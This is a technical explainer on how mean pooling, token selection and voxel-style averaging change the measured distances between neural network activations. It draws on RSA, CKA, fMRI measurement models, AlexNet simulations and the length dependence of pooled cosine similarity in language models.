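# How pooling, token selection and sparse sampling distort the measured geometry of neural network activations

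## What is representational geometry, and how can reading it change it?

Representational geometry is the pattern of distances between the vectors that a network assigns to different inputs. For example, a language model's activity for "the cat slept" may lie near its activity for "a kitten dozed" and far from its activity for "interest rates rose". Those distances are part of the model's geometry. The idea came to machine learning from psychology and neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, treat the activity of a brain region as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Each image in a set then corresponds to a point, and the distances between points show which images produce distinct activity and which produce nearly the same activity.

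The same description fits an artificial network, with the large advantage that a researcher can record every number in it. But the researcher still has to turn those numbers into one point per input, and the way they do this can change which inputs look alike.

### From a text to a point

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has one vector per token, called the token's hidden state, and each number in that vector is the activity of one unit. The hidden state depends on the surrounding text as well as on the token. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that, in three early language models, the vectors for the same word differed from sentence to sentence, more so in the upper layers.

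Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 units per hidden state, so a text of 100 tokens yields about 13 million numbers. Choosing one layer leaves a table of 100 rows and 4,096 columns. A shorter text gives fewer rows, and there is no obvious way to subtract one table from the other. Pooling avoids this problem by turning the hidden states of many tokens into one vector. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which looks for traces of a concept in Llama after the model has been prompted to avoid it, averages the hidden states of all tokens except padding (the filler that brings texts to equal length).

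One reason to compare geometries is to compare the systems that produce them. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) investigated whether networks that start from different random weights end up with similar representations, and which layer of one corresponds to which layer of another. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compares models with recordings from the visual system. In both cases, unit 17 of one system has no counterpart in the other, so the systems can't be compared unit by unit, but the distance between input 3 and input 8 can be measured in each.

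Researchers also look for concepts in activations and use what they find to build monitors. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probing began as a diagnostic technique and came to be used to monitor models for misuse and deception. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software that runs probes inside a live model server, where they can stop a generation before the offending tokens appear.

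A linear probe projects the cloud of points onto one axis, while *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains that the full table of distances captures what is available in all such projections, provided the noise is equal in every direction. So if a pooling step moves two texts onto the same point, no later probe can tell them apart. But we can infer little about the geometry from a probe that works. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) points out that a decoder should be able to tell one particular cat picture from one particular dog picture even from activity in the retina, where cats and dogs as categories are thoroughly mixed.

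### Distances, and tables of distances

Two measures of closeness recur throughout this literature. For vectors $x$ and $y$, the squared Euclidean distance and the cosine similarity are

$$\|x-y\|^2=\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

Euclidean distance and cosine respond to different changes. Adding the same vector to every input's vector preserves all Euclidean distances but can change every cosine. Doubling the length of one vector changes its distances to the others but not its cosines. Squared distances don't satisfy the triangle inequality (the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line have squared distances 1, 1 and 4), but they add up over units and over tokens, a property used in the algebra below.

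The representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, is the table of distances between every pair of inputs. With $N$ inputs, it has $N(N-1)/2$ distinct entries. Euclidean distances determine the cloud of points except for its position and orientation, so the RDM keeps the arrangement of the inputs and discards how individual units responded. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show how populations of neurons with different individual responses can produce the same RDM.

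Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by correlating their RDMs, usually with Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\rho_s\big(\mathrm{RDM}_X,\ \mathrm{RDM}_Y\big),$$

where the correlation runs over the distinct pairs. RSA is more a recipe than a measure, since the analyst still picks the distance and the type of correlation.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works with inner products instead. Let $X$ and $Y$ be tables of activations from two systems, one row per input, and subtract each column's mean. Linear CKA is

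$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals the sum of products of matching entries in $XX^{\top}$ and $YY^{\top}$, the two tables of inner products between inputs, so CKA is in effect a cosine between those tables. It runs from 0 to 1. The two approaches are close relatives. Writing $K$ for a table of inner products, the squared distance between inputs $a$ and $b$ is $K_{aa}+K_{bb}-2K_{ab}$, and *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses this to prove that RSA with Euclidean distances depends on nothing beyond the inner products.

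Linear CKA stays the same when all the activations are rotated or multiplied by one number, but it changes when one direction is stretched more than another. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. They proved that any measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same score to all representations with at least as many units as inputs (barring degenerate cases). Such a measure is useless for wide layers and small datasets, even though the next layer could undo these transformations with its weights. They also found that networks trained from different starting points share their large directions of variation. Relative scale is therefore part of what the networks have in common, so a reading that changes it changes a real feature of the geometry.

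The spread of the cloud needs its own number. The participation ratio estimates how many directions carry substantial variance, from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

Two equal, nonzero eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 2. If one shrinks to half the other, the ratio falls to 1.8, but the rank, which is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, stays at 2. This is why *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) calls the ratio "softer" than the rank.

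Cosine similarity depends on where the cloud sits, but the participation ratio doesn't, because covariance is computed around the mean. Suppose every hidden state is a shared vector $m$ plus an individual part with average squared length $s^2$, and that the individual parts are unrelated to each other and to $m$. The typical cosine between two states is then roughly $\|m\|^2/(\|m\|^2+s^2)$. With $\|m\|=3$ and $s=1$, this is 0.9, even though the states have nothing in common except $m$. The tendency of hidden states to share a direction, so that even unrelated ones have high cosine similarity, is called anisotropy. In GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, Ethayarajh measured an average cosine between randomly chosen words of about 0.6 in layers 2 through 8, rising to nearly 1 in the last layer.

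A raw cosine is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In a layer where random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less similar than random words are on average. Ethayarajh subtracts the random-word average for this reason. A high average cosine also doesn't show that the cloud of points is flat or narrow. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that the average depends on the mean of the data, regardless of how the points spread around it, so the same cloud scores as perfectly isotropic on this measure once the data is centered. Very few units may also account for most of the common direction's length. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) broke the cosine into contributions from single units and found that a handful of "rogue" units dominate it.

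### A reading as a matrix

Neuroscientists have long worked with incomplete measurements of brain activity. An electrode array samples a few neurons out of millions, and a brain scanner blends the activity of many thousands. In *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements*, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2016) proposed pairing every hypothesis about the brain with a measurement model, an explicit account of how the recorded numbers arise from the underlying activity. Researchers can then compare the data with the measurements the hypothesis predicts, rather than with the activity it predicts.

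In the simplest measurement model each recorded number is a weighted sum of the underlying ones. Stack the weights into a matrix $M$, so that the underlying vector $x$ shows up in the data as $Mx$. The recorded squared distance between two inputs is

$$\|Mx-My\|^2=\|M(x-y)\|^2=(x-y)^{\top}M^{\top}M\,(x-y).$$

The reading affects the geometry only through $M^{\top}M$. If this matrix acts like a multiple of the identity, $c\,I$, every squared distance is multiplied by $c$, and neither RSA nor CKA changes. It only has to act this way on the differences between the inputs under study, because only those differences affect the RDM. Otherwise, some differences grow relative to others, and any difference in the null space of $M$ vanishes.

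Random weights are instructive here. Draw the weights for $k$ recorded channels independently, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and write $\Delta=x-y$. The expected squared distance is

$$k\Big[\sigma^2\|\Delta\|^2+\mu^2\Big(\sum_i\Delta_i\Big)^2\Big].$$

When the mean is zero, the second term drops out and the reading doesn't distort the geometry on average. When the weights are positive, as in most forms of averaging, the second term magnifies any difference in total activity. *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* describes this effect in brain scans as a uniform stretching along the direction in which all neurons rise together. Random weights are therefore not enough to preserve the geometry, because their signs also matter.

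Researchers transform artificial network activations in three ways before computing distances. Averaging combines several hidden states or units into one. Selecting keeps some tokens or units and drops the rest. $M^{\top}M$ is then a diagonal matrix with ones for the kept coordinates and zeros for the others, so the measured distance includes only the kept coordinates. Recoding writes the activations in new coordinates. A rotation is a recoding with $M^{\top}M=I$, which preserves distances. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary, also recodes activations, but nonlinearly, so no single $M$ describes it.

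All three turn up in ordinary probing work. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tests probes on the mean over tokens, the last token, each unit's maximum over tokens, a weighted sum, and selected entries from a sparse autoencoder. The identity covers the mean and the last token, at least for texts of equal length. It doesn't cover the maximum, or any weighting that depends on the text, because then each text in effect has its own $M$. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token and averages the scores, which is the same as scoring the average activation if the score is purely linear.

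### Four short texts

A tiny case shows how much a plain average can do. Let there be two possible hidden states, $u=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$, and four texts of two tokens each: $A=(u,v)$, $B=(v,u)$, $C=(u,u)$ and $D=(v,v)$. With the tokens kept apart, each text is a vector of four numbers; $A$, for instance, is $(1,0,0,1)$. Averaging turns $A$ and $B$ both into $(0.5,0.5)$. These are the squared distances:

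| Pair | Tokens kept apart | Averaged | Last token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| C–D | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| A–C | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A–D | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B–C | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B–D | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

Before averaging, $A$ and $B$ were tied with $C$ and $D$ as the most distant pair. After averaging, $A$ and $B$ are identical, while $C$ and $D$ are still the most distant pair. This happens because $M^{\top}M$ multiplies a difference by one half when both tokens change in the same way, as from $C$ to $D$, and by zero when they change in opposite ways, as from $A$ to $B$. If it halved every difference, the averaged column would be 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the relative distances would be preserved.

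The Pearson correlation between the first two columns is about 0.38, but Spearman's rank correlation, the usual choice in RSA, is exactly 0. Linear CKA between the two versions is about 0.71, and the participation ratio drops from 2 to 1. All four measures come from the same four texts and the same averaging step, so a reader who saw only one of them could conclude that averaging had preserved most of the geometry or none of it.

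Keeping only the last token instead merges $A$ with $D$ and $B$ with $C$, and leaves the other four pairs equally far apart. The resulting geometry has a Pearson correlation of 0.5 with the full geometry.

The example may lose more information than a real network would, because $v$ is the same vector whether it follows $u$ or opens the text, whereas a real hidden state contains some information about the text before it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that single activations already contain earlier context in compressed and filtered form, and that pooling across the text recovers signal that no single position retains. So an average over real hidden states may keep some information about word order, and a last token may keep some information about the first, but experiments are needed to measure how much.

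### Distorted relative to what?

A scanner limits what a neuroscientist can measure, and nobody can go back and read the missing neurons. In an artificial network every activation is available, so any change in the geometry comes from an analyst's averaging, selection or recoding. This makes the problem more tractable, because the analyst can always recompute the distances without that step. It also makes it less clear what the correct geometry would have been.

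Calling averaging a distortion in the four-text example assumes that the token sequence is the thing of interest. If a researcher cares only about which words a text contains, $A$ and $B$ should coincide because they contain the same words, and the column that keeps the tokens separate is misleading. Another researcher may want the geometry of the activity at a single token, with the units as coordinates. Dropping a unit distorts that geometry, while a rotation does not. A third may care about the features that the network computes, regardless of which units carry them. If a layer holds more features than it has units (superposition), the complete hidden state is already a reading $Mx$ of those features, with an $M$ learned in training, so even a researcher who discards nothing sees the features distorted.

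A principled argument for Euclidean distance in neuroscience relies on noise that language models essentially lack. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, explain that if every neuron carries independent Gaussian noise of equal size, the distance between two stimuli determines how well an ideal observer could tell them apart. But a language model given the same text twice produces essentially the same hidden states. Without noise, any two texts at a distance above zero are perfectly distinguishable in principle. In a network, distance probably tracks something closer to how easily a later layer, or a probe with limited training data, can separate two texts, which depends on what that layer or probe reads.

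Researchers also disagree about whether everything in the activations should count. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that RSA and CKA are affected by factors that make no difference to the task a network performs, so two networks with the same solution can score as dissimilar. It proposes a correction that isolates the task-relevant part of the activations. This part is a fourth possible target, and it seems better than the raw activity for judging whether two networks solve a problem in the same way. It would be a poor target for a safety monitor, which may well need to detect something the task did not require.

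Showing that a result is wrong, rather than just different, requires a reference from outside the comparison. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used distances between vowels in the plane defined by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Standard signal processing recovers these resonances from the recording without using the models under test. They compared 27 representations in fifteen languages with this reference, averaging each model's activity first within a vowel token and then over all tokens with the same label. The reference describes one measurable property of sound and does not establish what a speech model ought to represent.

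Some analysis choices mattered far more than others. If two analysts each picked five English vowel categories at random, their estimates of trained models' advantage over simple sound spectra would differ by 0.146 on average, although the advantage itself was only 0.0545. Summarizing each category by its median instead of its mean made little difference. Merging the 28 English vowel categories into twelve, and so averaging over broader groups, raised the RSA scores of the six weakest representations by 0.1225 but those of the six strongest by only 0.0284. It also shrank one strong model's lead over untrained copies of its own architecture from 0.317 to 0.224. These effect sizes are for vowels and may not transfer to text.

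## What did brain imaging research learn about measurements that average neurons?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures neural activity indirectly, by tracking blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. Each voxel's signal reflects tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, and some of it comes from neurons outside the voxel because blood carries it in. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, who proposed measurement models with fMRI in mind, approximate a voxel's signal as a weighted average of the activity of nearby neurons, with weights that fall off with distance along a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve.

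Averaging of this kind weakens some differences much more than others. In primary visual cortex (V1), neighboring neurons respond to nearly the same spot in the visual field but can prefer edges of different orientations. A voxel in V1 therefore averages over many orientations at roughly one position, which preserves the information about position but cancels most of the information about orientation.

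Averaging shrinks fine patterns of activity far more than coarse ones. If activity varies along the cortex as a sine wave with wavelength $\lambda$, averaging it with a Gaussian of standard deviation $s$ multiplies its amplitude by $e^{-2\pi^2 s^2/\lambda^2}$. About 3% of the amplitude remains when the wavelength equals the Gaussian's full width at half its maximum, and 96.5% remains when the wavelength is ten times that width. Squared distances between such patterns scale with the square of the amplitude, so they fall to about 0.1% and 93% of their original values.

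### A worst case in visual cortex

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen constructed an example in which this loss turns the geometry upside down. It has eight images of a disc, with a bar in the left half, the right half or both, and every bar is either horizontal or vertical. Separate sets of V1 neurons respond to each orientation in each half. To put numbers on the example, let each of these four sets have activity 1 when its bar is present and 0 otherwise, and let one voxel cover each half of the disc and add up the two sets there. The squared distances are then:

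| Difference between the two images | Neurons | Voxels |
|---|---|---|
| Both bars turned | 4 | 0 |
| One bar turned | 2 | 0 |
| One bar added | 1 | 1 |
| One bar added, the other turned | 3 | 1 |
| A single bar on the left instead of the right | 2 | 2 |

Two images that differ by turning both bars are as far apart as possible in the neurons but identical in the voxels. The same kind of cancellation merged two of the four short texts in the earlier example. Over all 28 pairs of images, the Pearson correlation between the neuron RDM and the voxel RDM is about −0.21, consistent with the negative correlation Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen expected.

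The sign of the correlation depends on how completely the orientations cancel. If each voxel weights the two orientations by independent random numbers between 0 and 1, turning a bar still changes the signal somewhat, and the correlation computed from the expected distances rises to about +0.26, which is still low for two measurements of the same neurons. Real voxels seem to keep some orientation information, and the two authors say that the reversal holds for this set of images and not in general.

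Motor cortex recordings show something similar. *Structure of population activity in primary motor cortex for single finger flexion* (Arbuckle, Weiler and colleagues, 2020) compared brain scans of nine people with recordings of single neurons from two monkeys. Both the people and the monkeys pressed with one finger at a time, either flexing or extending it. In the human scans, different fingers produced distinct patterns, but flexing and extending the same finger produced very similar ones. In the monkeys, neuron activity differed clearly by both finger and direction.

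Local averaging would explain this if the neurons for flexing and extending a finger sit close together and those for different fingers sit farther apart. But fMRI mainly reflects the input to a region and the activity circulating within it, so similar input to a finger's flexion and extension neurons would produce the same result. Arbuckle and colleagues consider both explanations plausible and compatible. They also compared different species, so their results can't show how much of the discrepancy comes from the scanner.

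### Why random mixing does less damage

It would be natural to blame these problems on numbers, since a few hundred voxels stand in for millions of neurons. But if the mixing is random, the number of channels matters surprisingly little. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984, concerns $N$ points in a space with any number of dimensions. In one standard version, some linear map into $k$ dimensions preserves every squared distance to within a fraction $\varepsilon$, provided that

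$$k\ \ge\ \frac{4\ln N}{\varepsilon^2/2-\varepsilon^3/3}.$$

The map in the proof is a projection of the points onto randomly oriented axes. For 92 inputs and an error of at most 30%, the formula gives 503 dimensions as sufficient. This number doesn't depend on the size of the original space, so it is the same whether the region has ten thousand neurons or ten billion. Doubling the number of inputs adds only 77 dimensions.

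The 30% figure bounds the error for the worst of the 4,186 pairs. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean zero, the relative error in a single squared distance has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/k}$ for $k$ channels, or about 6% for 500 channels.

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen apply the same reasoning to electrodes that record a random subset of neurons. For this to work, the differences must also be spread over many neurons, which the lemma doesn't guarantee. If only three neurons respond differently to two images, a random sample will usually miss the difference.

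Voxels don't mix neurons randomly. They average neighbors, and their weights are positive, because more neural activity generally means more signal. As the previous section showed, positive weights magnify any difference in total activity. The voxels simulated in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* have weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12 and a squared mean of 1/4. The expected squared distance per voxel is therefore one twelfth of the summed squared differences between two images' features, plus one quarter of the squared difference in their total activity. (The paper's methods section swaps the two fractions, contrary to the derivation in its appendix.)

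With 100 features, the expected voxel distance between two images is about 2,508 if every feature rises by 1 from one image to the next, but about 8.3 if 50 rise by 1 and 50 fall by 1. The squared distance between the original features is 100 in both cases, so the measurement makes the first difference 301 times as large as the second.

Adding voxels does not correct the distortion, because the estimate converges on the distorted distances. In the simulation described below, Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen repeatedly drew fresh sets of 500 voxels and got almost the same RDM every time. An RDM that replicates well across sets of voxels is therefore not evidence that the neurons have the same geometry.

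### A simulated scan of AlexNet

To test whether such distortions lead to wrong conclusions, the two authors needed a stand-in for the brain whose workings they already knew. They used AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognizes objects in photographs. Each of its first five layers is convolutional, meaning it is a stack of maps, one per visual feature, each laid out like the image. This resembles V1, where many features share each position. Because every unit has a location, it is also clear which units a voxel would average.

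Each of the five layers served in turn as the brain region under study. The simulated scans for each layer covered 12 subjects looking at 92 photographs of objects. A simulated voxel took a Gaussian average around one position in every map, then combined these averages using random positive weights. Each subject had 500 voxels and their own noise level and averaging width, which ranged from 0 to 16 grid steps. The analysis did not use these settings, which would be unknown in a real experiment.

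They began with ordinary RSA, correlating each subject's RDM with the RDMs of all five layers, computed from the original units without averaging. Even the true model can't reach a correlation of 1 when the data are noisy and the subjects differ, so researchers judge these correlations against an estimated noise ceiling, the score that the true model would be expected to reach.

The ceiling has an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound is the score of the RDM that best fits all the subjects' RDMs at once, which no model can beat. The lower bound comes from fitting the best RDM to all subjects but one, scoring it on the subject left out, and averaging the scores after repeating this for each subject. A model that scores below the lower bound is missing something the subjects have in common.

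When the data came from any of layers 2 to 5, the layer that had generated the data scored below the ceiling. For data from layer 3 or layer 4, a wrong layer scored higher than the right one. Only layer 1 reached the ceiling. This may be because its maps are 55 steps wide, while those of the last three layers are only 13 steps wide, so the same range of averaging widths blurs a much smaller part of the image in layer 1.

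The noise was deliberately high, and few differences between layers were statistically significant, so a careful analyst would not have concluded that one layer fit best. Every candidate also fell short of the noise ceiling, which was a useful warning that each lacked something. But this gap did not show that the missing part was a model of the scanner.

Two RDMs from the same layer with different averaging widths were often less alike than two RDMs from different layers. A researcher who compares brain scans with a network and ignores the averaging could therefore be ranking layers largely by how well they reproduce the blur it causes. However, the averaged data still contained enough information to identify the layer if the analysis accounted for the width. As the width changed, each layer's RDM moved along a curve, and the curves of the five layers never crossed.

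### Probabilistic RSA

The obvious way to account for the averaging is to fit each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the layer's units. With 200,000 units and 500 voxels, this requires estimating 100 million weights, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions about them. Analysts usually assume only that the weights are small, which allows negative weights and any spatial arrangement, even though researchers know that a voxel averages nearby neurons with positive weights.

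Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen avoid the problem with a method they call probabilistic RSA, which predicts the RDM rather than the individual voxels. Since the RDM hardly depends on which 500 voxels one samples, they only have to know what kind of averaging voxels do, not which neurons contribute to which voxel.

Brain imaging research relies on distances that noise does not inflate. If a person sees the same image twice, noise makes the two recorded patterns differ a little, so the measured squared distance is positive even though the true one is zero. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues calculated the size of this bias in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020). Averaging the patterns over $M$ repeated runs before computing squared distances leaves a bias of $v/M$ per channel, where $v$ is the noise variance of the difference between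 two patterns in a single run.

If noise added the same amount to every pair's distance, it wouldn't affect a correlation between RDMs, but noise often differs between pairs. In one of their simulations, the data were pure noise, slightly correlated between neighboring conditions. Two models were compared using the plain distances, and although neither model was correct, the same one was favored in 76.8% of the simulated experiments.

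Cross-validated distances remove the bias. Write $\delta_m$ for the measured difference between two patterns in run $m$. Instead of multiplying a difference by itself, the analyst multiplies differences from separate runs:

$$\tilde d=\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{n\neq m}\delta_m\cdot\delta_n.$$

Noise is independent between runs, so the products of noise from different runs average to zero, and $\tilde d$ is correct on average. For two identical patterns, it is negative about as often as positive. In the pure-noise simulation, the preference for one model disappeared. However, $\tilde d$ is noisier than the plain estimate. When the true distance is zero, its variance with $M$ runs is $M/(M-1)$ times as large, which is double for two runs but only 14% more for eight.

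Probabilistic RSA starts from the 4,186 cross-validated distances of one subject, collected in a vector $d$. (The authors first rescale the voxels so that the noise is equally strong in every direction.) For each candidate layer, the analysis goes as follows:

1. Pick one of 20 averaging widths, equally spaced from 0 to 16 grid steps.
2. Smooth the layer's maps by that width, combine them with random positive weights, and compute the response of a large sample of simulated voxels to each image.
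3. Compute the noise-free distances $r$ between these responses.
4. Multiply $r$ by the scale that brings it closest to the data in the least-squares sense, $s=(r\cdot d)/(r\cdot r)$. The overall strength of a scanner's signal is arbitrary, so only the relative distances count.
5. Calculate the likelihood of $d$, treating it as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution centered on $s\,r$. The covariance of this distribution describes how noise affects each distance and how errors in different distances go together. For example, two distances that involve the same image share that image's noise.
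6. Do the same for the other 19 widths and average the likelihoods.

If the analyst considers all five layers equally plausible beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability of layer $m$ as

$$p(m\mid d)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{20}p(d\mid m,\theta_i)}{\sum_{m'}\sum_{i=1}^{20}p(d\mid m',\theta_i)},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th width. For a group of subjects, the analyst multiplies their probabilities for each layer and rescales the products to add up to 1. Averaging over the widths, rather than keeping the best one, stops a layer from winning through a lucky match. A layer that fits the data at one width and fails at the other 19 keeps only a twentieth of its best likelihood.

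Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen first ran the method without the measurement model, using the RDMs of the original units. It identified layers 1 and 3 correctly, but for data from layers 2, 4 and 5 it wrongly assigned a probability of nearly 1 to layer 3. This is arguably worse than the result of ordinary RSA on the same data, which at least showed that the candidates fitted badly. The probabilities must add up to 1 over the five candidates, so they can't all be low even if every candidate fits badly.

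With the measurement model included, the method picked the right layer in 58 of the 60 single-subject datasets. At the group level it did so in all five cases, again with probabilities close to 1. The simulated averaging probably contributed more to this accuracy than the Bayesian part of the method. When the researchers simply correlated simulated RDMs with each other across all layers and widths, the best match always came from the correct layer. They suggest that ordinary RSA could use measurement models as well.

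The test favored the method because the data came from the same kind of averaging that the analysis assumed, and only the width, the noise, the feature weights and the voxel positions were unknown. The paper reports this limitation and others. The method had not been tested on real fMRI data, and it had no way to detect that every candidate was wrong. It also estimated the scale and the noise covariance from the same data that it then scored, which might bias the result.

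### When the averaging is only partly known

*Statistical inference on representational geometries* tests the less favorable case where the researcher doesn't know how the voxels average. The simulation again used AlexNet, now with photographs from a larger collection. The true voxels averaged over a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5% of the image width and gave the features random weights between 0 and 1. The candidate models combined different guesses about the Gaussian's width and the feature weights.

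The analysts either kept the features separate, replaced them with their average, or used the mixture of the two that random positive weights produce. Spatial averaging ranged from none to the whole image. Some models used a fixed guess about the averaging. Others used whichever of eight averaging widths fitted best, or blended four extreme RDMs (separate or averaged features, each with either no spatial averaging or complete spatial averaging) in the best-fitting proportions.

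Flexible models fit noise more easily, so the analysts fitted each one to some of the subjects and images, and scored it on different subjects and images.

The candidate layers were easiest to tell apart when the assumed averaging was exactly right. Flexible models that allowed for averaging over both space and features came reasonably close. Models that ignored either kind of averaging discriminated less well and systematically favored a wrong layer. This was true even of the model with an adjustable spatial averaging width that kept the features separate, because no amount of spatial blur reproduces the effect of adding features together. A flexible measurement model protects against this error only if its options include something close to the real measurement.

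When measurement channels are scarce, averaging over a neighborhood can be more informative than measuring single units. With only 100 voxels, a moderate averaging width made the layers easier to tell apart than no averaging did, because 100 single points cover a map poorly.

The paper also points to a weakness in probabilistic RSA that is unrelated to voxels. Multiplying probabilities across subjects supports conclusions only about these 92 images, while researchers usually want to know about images in general. In simulations where the images were a random sample from a larger set, standard tests that considered only the variation between subjects gave a false winner in up to 60% of experiments with 40 subjects. A Bayesian method could account for the choice of images, but it would need a model of how RDMs vary between sets of images. The paper offers no such model and recommends resampling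 the images as well as the subjects.

They checked their statistics on real fMRI recordings from people and optical recordings of neurons in mice. In both cases, they used the average RDM from the full set of recordings made with the same instrument as the "true" RDM of a brain area. This is a fair test of whether conclusions from a small sample hold for a larger one, but it can't reveal a distortion present in both samples.

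### Face recognition, with and without averaging

*Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses* applied a measurement model to real scans. Ten people looked at 12 computer-generated faces, each in left and right half profile. The researchers tried to predict the distances between the fMRI responses to these faces with several models of how neurons might encode a face, from simple detectors of edges and stripes (Gabor filters) to units that respond more strongly the further a face departs from the average in some direction (ramp units). They fitted every model with and without an extra parameter that pulled each unit's response toward the mean of all units. A value of 0 left the responses unchanged, and a value of 1 replaced each one with the mean. They scored the models on people and faces not used for fitting.

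In the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces, averaging improved the predictions of both the Gabor and the ramp model and brought them up to the lower edge of the noise ceiling. It made no significant difference to models in which each unit prefers one particular face. The same people's judgments of how similar the faces looked served as a control, because those judgments aren't measured in voxels. Averaging hardly changed the fit to the judgments, as expected if the parameter captures something about the scanner.

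Activity in the fusiform face area changed little between the left and right views of a face. A model that averaged the responses of Gabor filters showed almost the same tolerance, although nothing in it recognizes faces, because mirror-image views activate mirror-image sets of filters with about the same mean response. Researchers would usually interpret such tolerance as a sign that the region recognizes a face from any angle, which takes sophisticated processing. Recordings from single neurons have found some that respond to a face from any angle, but these scans could look the same without them.

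One of the study's own checks does not fit well with the simplest version of this account. Distinctive faces produced stronger responses overall, and they also lay further apart in the scans than the researchers' reference model of face shape predicted. The account also attributes this stretching to averaging. If voxels were independent random mixtures with positive weights, removing the overall level of activity from each pattern should have removed most of the stretching. But when the researchers did this, the distances hardly changed (the distance matrices before and after correlated at 0.9 or higher). So the real averaging is probably more structured than independent random mixing, or part of the stretching is in the neurons.

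The model's main assumption is that neurons with different preferences are randomly intermixed, so every voxel averages a random subset. The paper describes this as problematic for early visual areas, where neurons with similar preferences lie together. The AlexNet simulations instead give every unit a fixed position on a map, but still mix the features at each position at random. Neither assumption comes from the scans. Researchers have to choose where a model's units would sit in the brain before they can simulate a voxel, and a different layout would predict a different RDM. AlexNet's maps suggest a layout, but the 4,096 units in one of Llama's hidden states have no positions on which to base one.

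## What does averaging over tokens do to the similarity between texts?

Mean pooling gives each of a text's $n$ hidden states a weight of $1/n$. Because researchers know these weights exactly, whereas they have to guess how a voxel weights its neurons, they can work out the effects of averaging in advance. Averaging makes long texts look more alike than short ones, whatever they are about, and discards information about how widely a text's tokens spread around their average.

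### Why long texts look alike

As in the earlier account of anisotropy, we model each hidden state as a shared vector plus an unrelated part, $h_i=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_i$, where each of the $d$ entries of $\varepsilon_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (Mitra and Kumar, 2026) uses this model to calculate the cosine between the averaged hidden states of two unrelated texts with $m$ and $n$ tokens.

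The average of $n$ independent noise vectors is $1/\sqrt n$ times as long as a single one, while the shared vector stays as it was. The expected squared length of the pooled vector is therefore $\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2d/n$. The noise in one text is unrelated to the noise in the other, so their inner product is $\|\mu\|^2$ on average. Dividing the inner product by the two lengths gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos]\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+\rho/m)(1+\rho/n)}},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{\|\mu\|^2}.$$

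The ratio $\rho$ compares the noise in a single token with the shared vector. Mitra and Kumar simulated random vectors with $d=4096$, $\sigma=1$ and $\|\mu\|=10$, so $\rho$ is about 41. With these settings, two unrelated texts have a similarity of about 0.20 at 10 tokens each, 0.71 at 100 and 0.96 at 1,000.

Averaging probably raises similarity less in real models than in the simulation. For single tokens, the formula gives a cosine of $1/(1+\rho)$, which is only 0.02 in the simulation. Mitra and Kumar note that random hidden states in real transformers often have a cosine above 0.5, which implies a $\rho$ below 1.

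| Tokens in each text | Cosine if ρ = 41 | Cosine if ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

For two texts of equal length the cosine is $n/(n+\rho)$, so length affects it most when $n$ is close to $\rho$. Even short texts have a cosine near 1 if the shared vector is very strong, and even long texts have a cosine near 0 if it is very weak.

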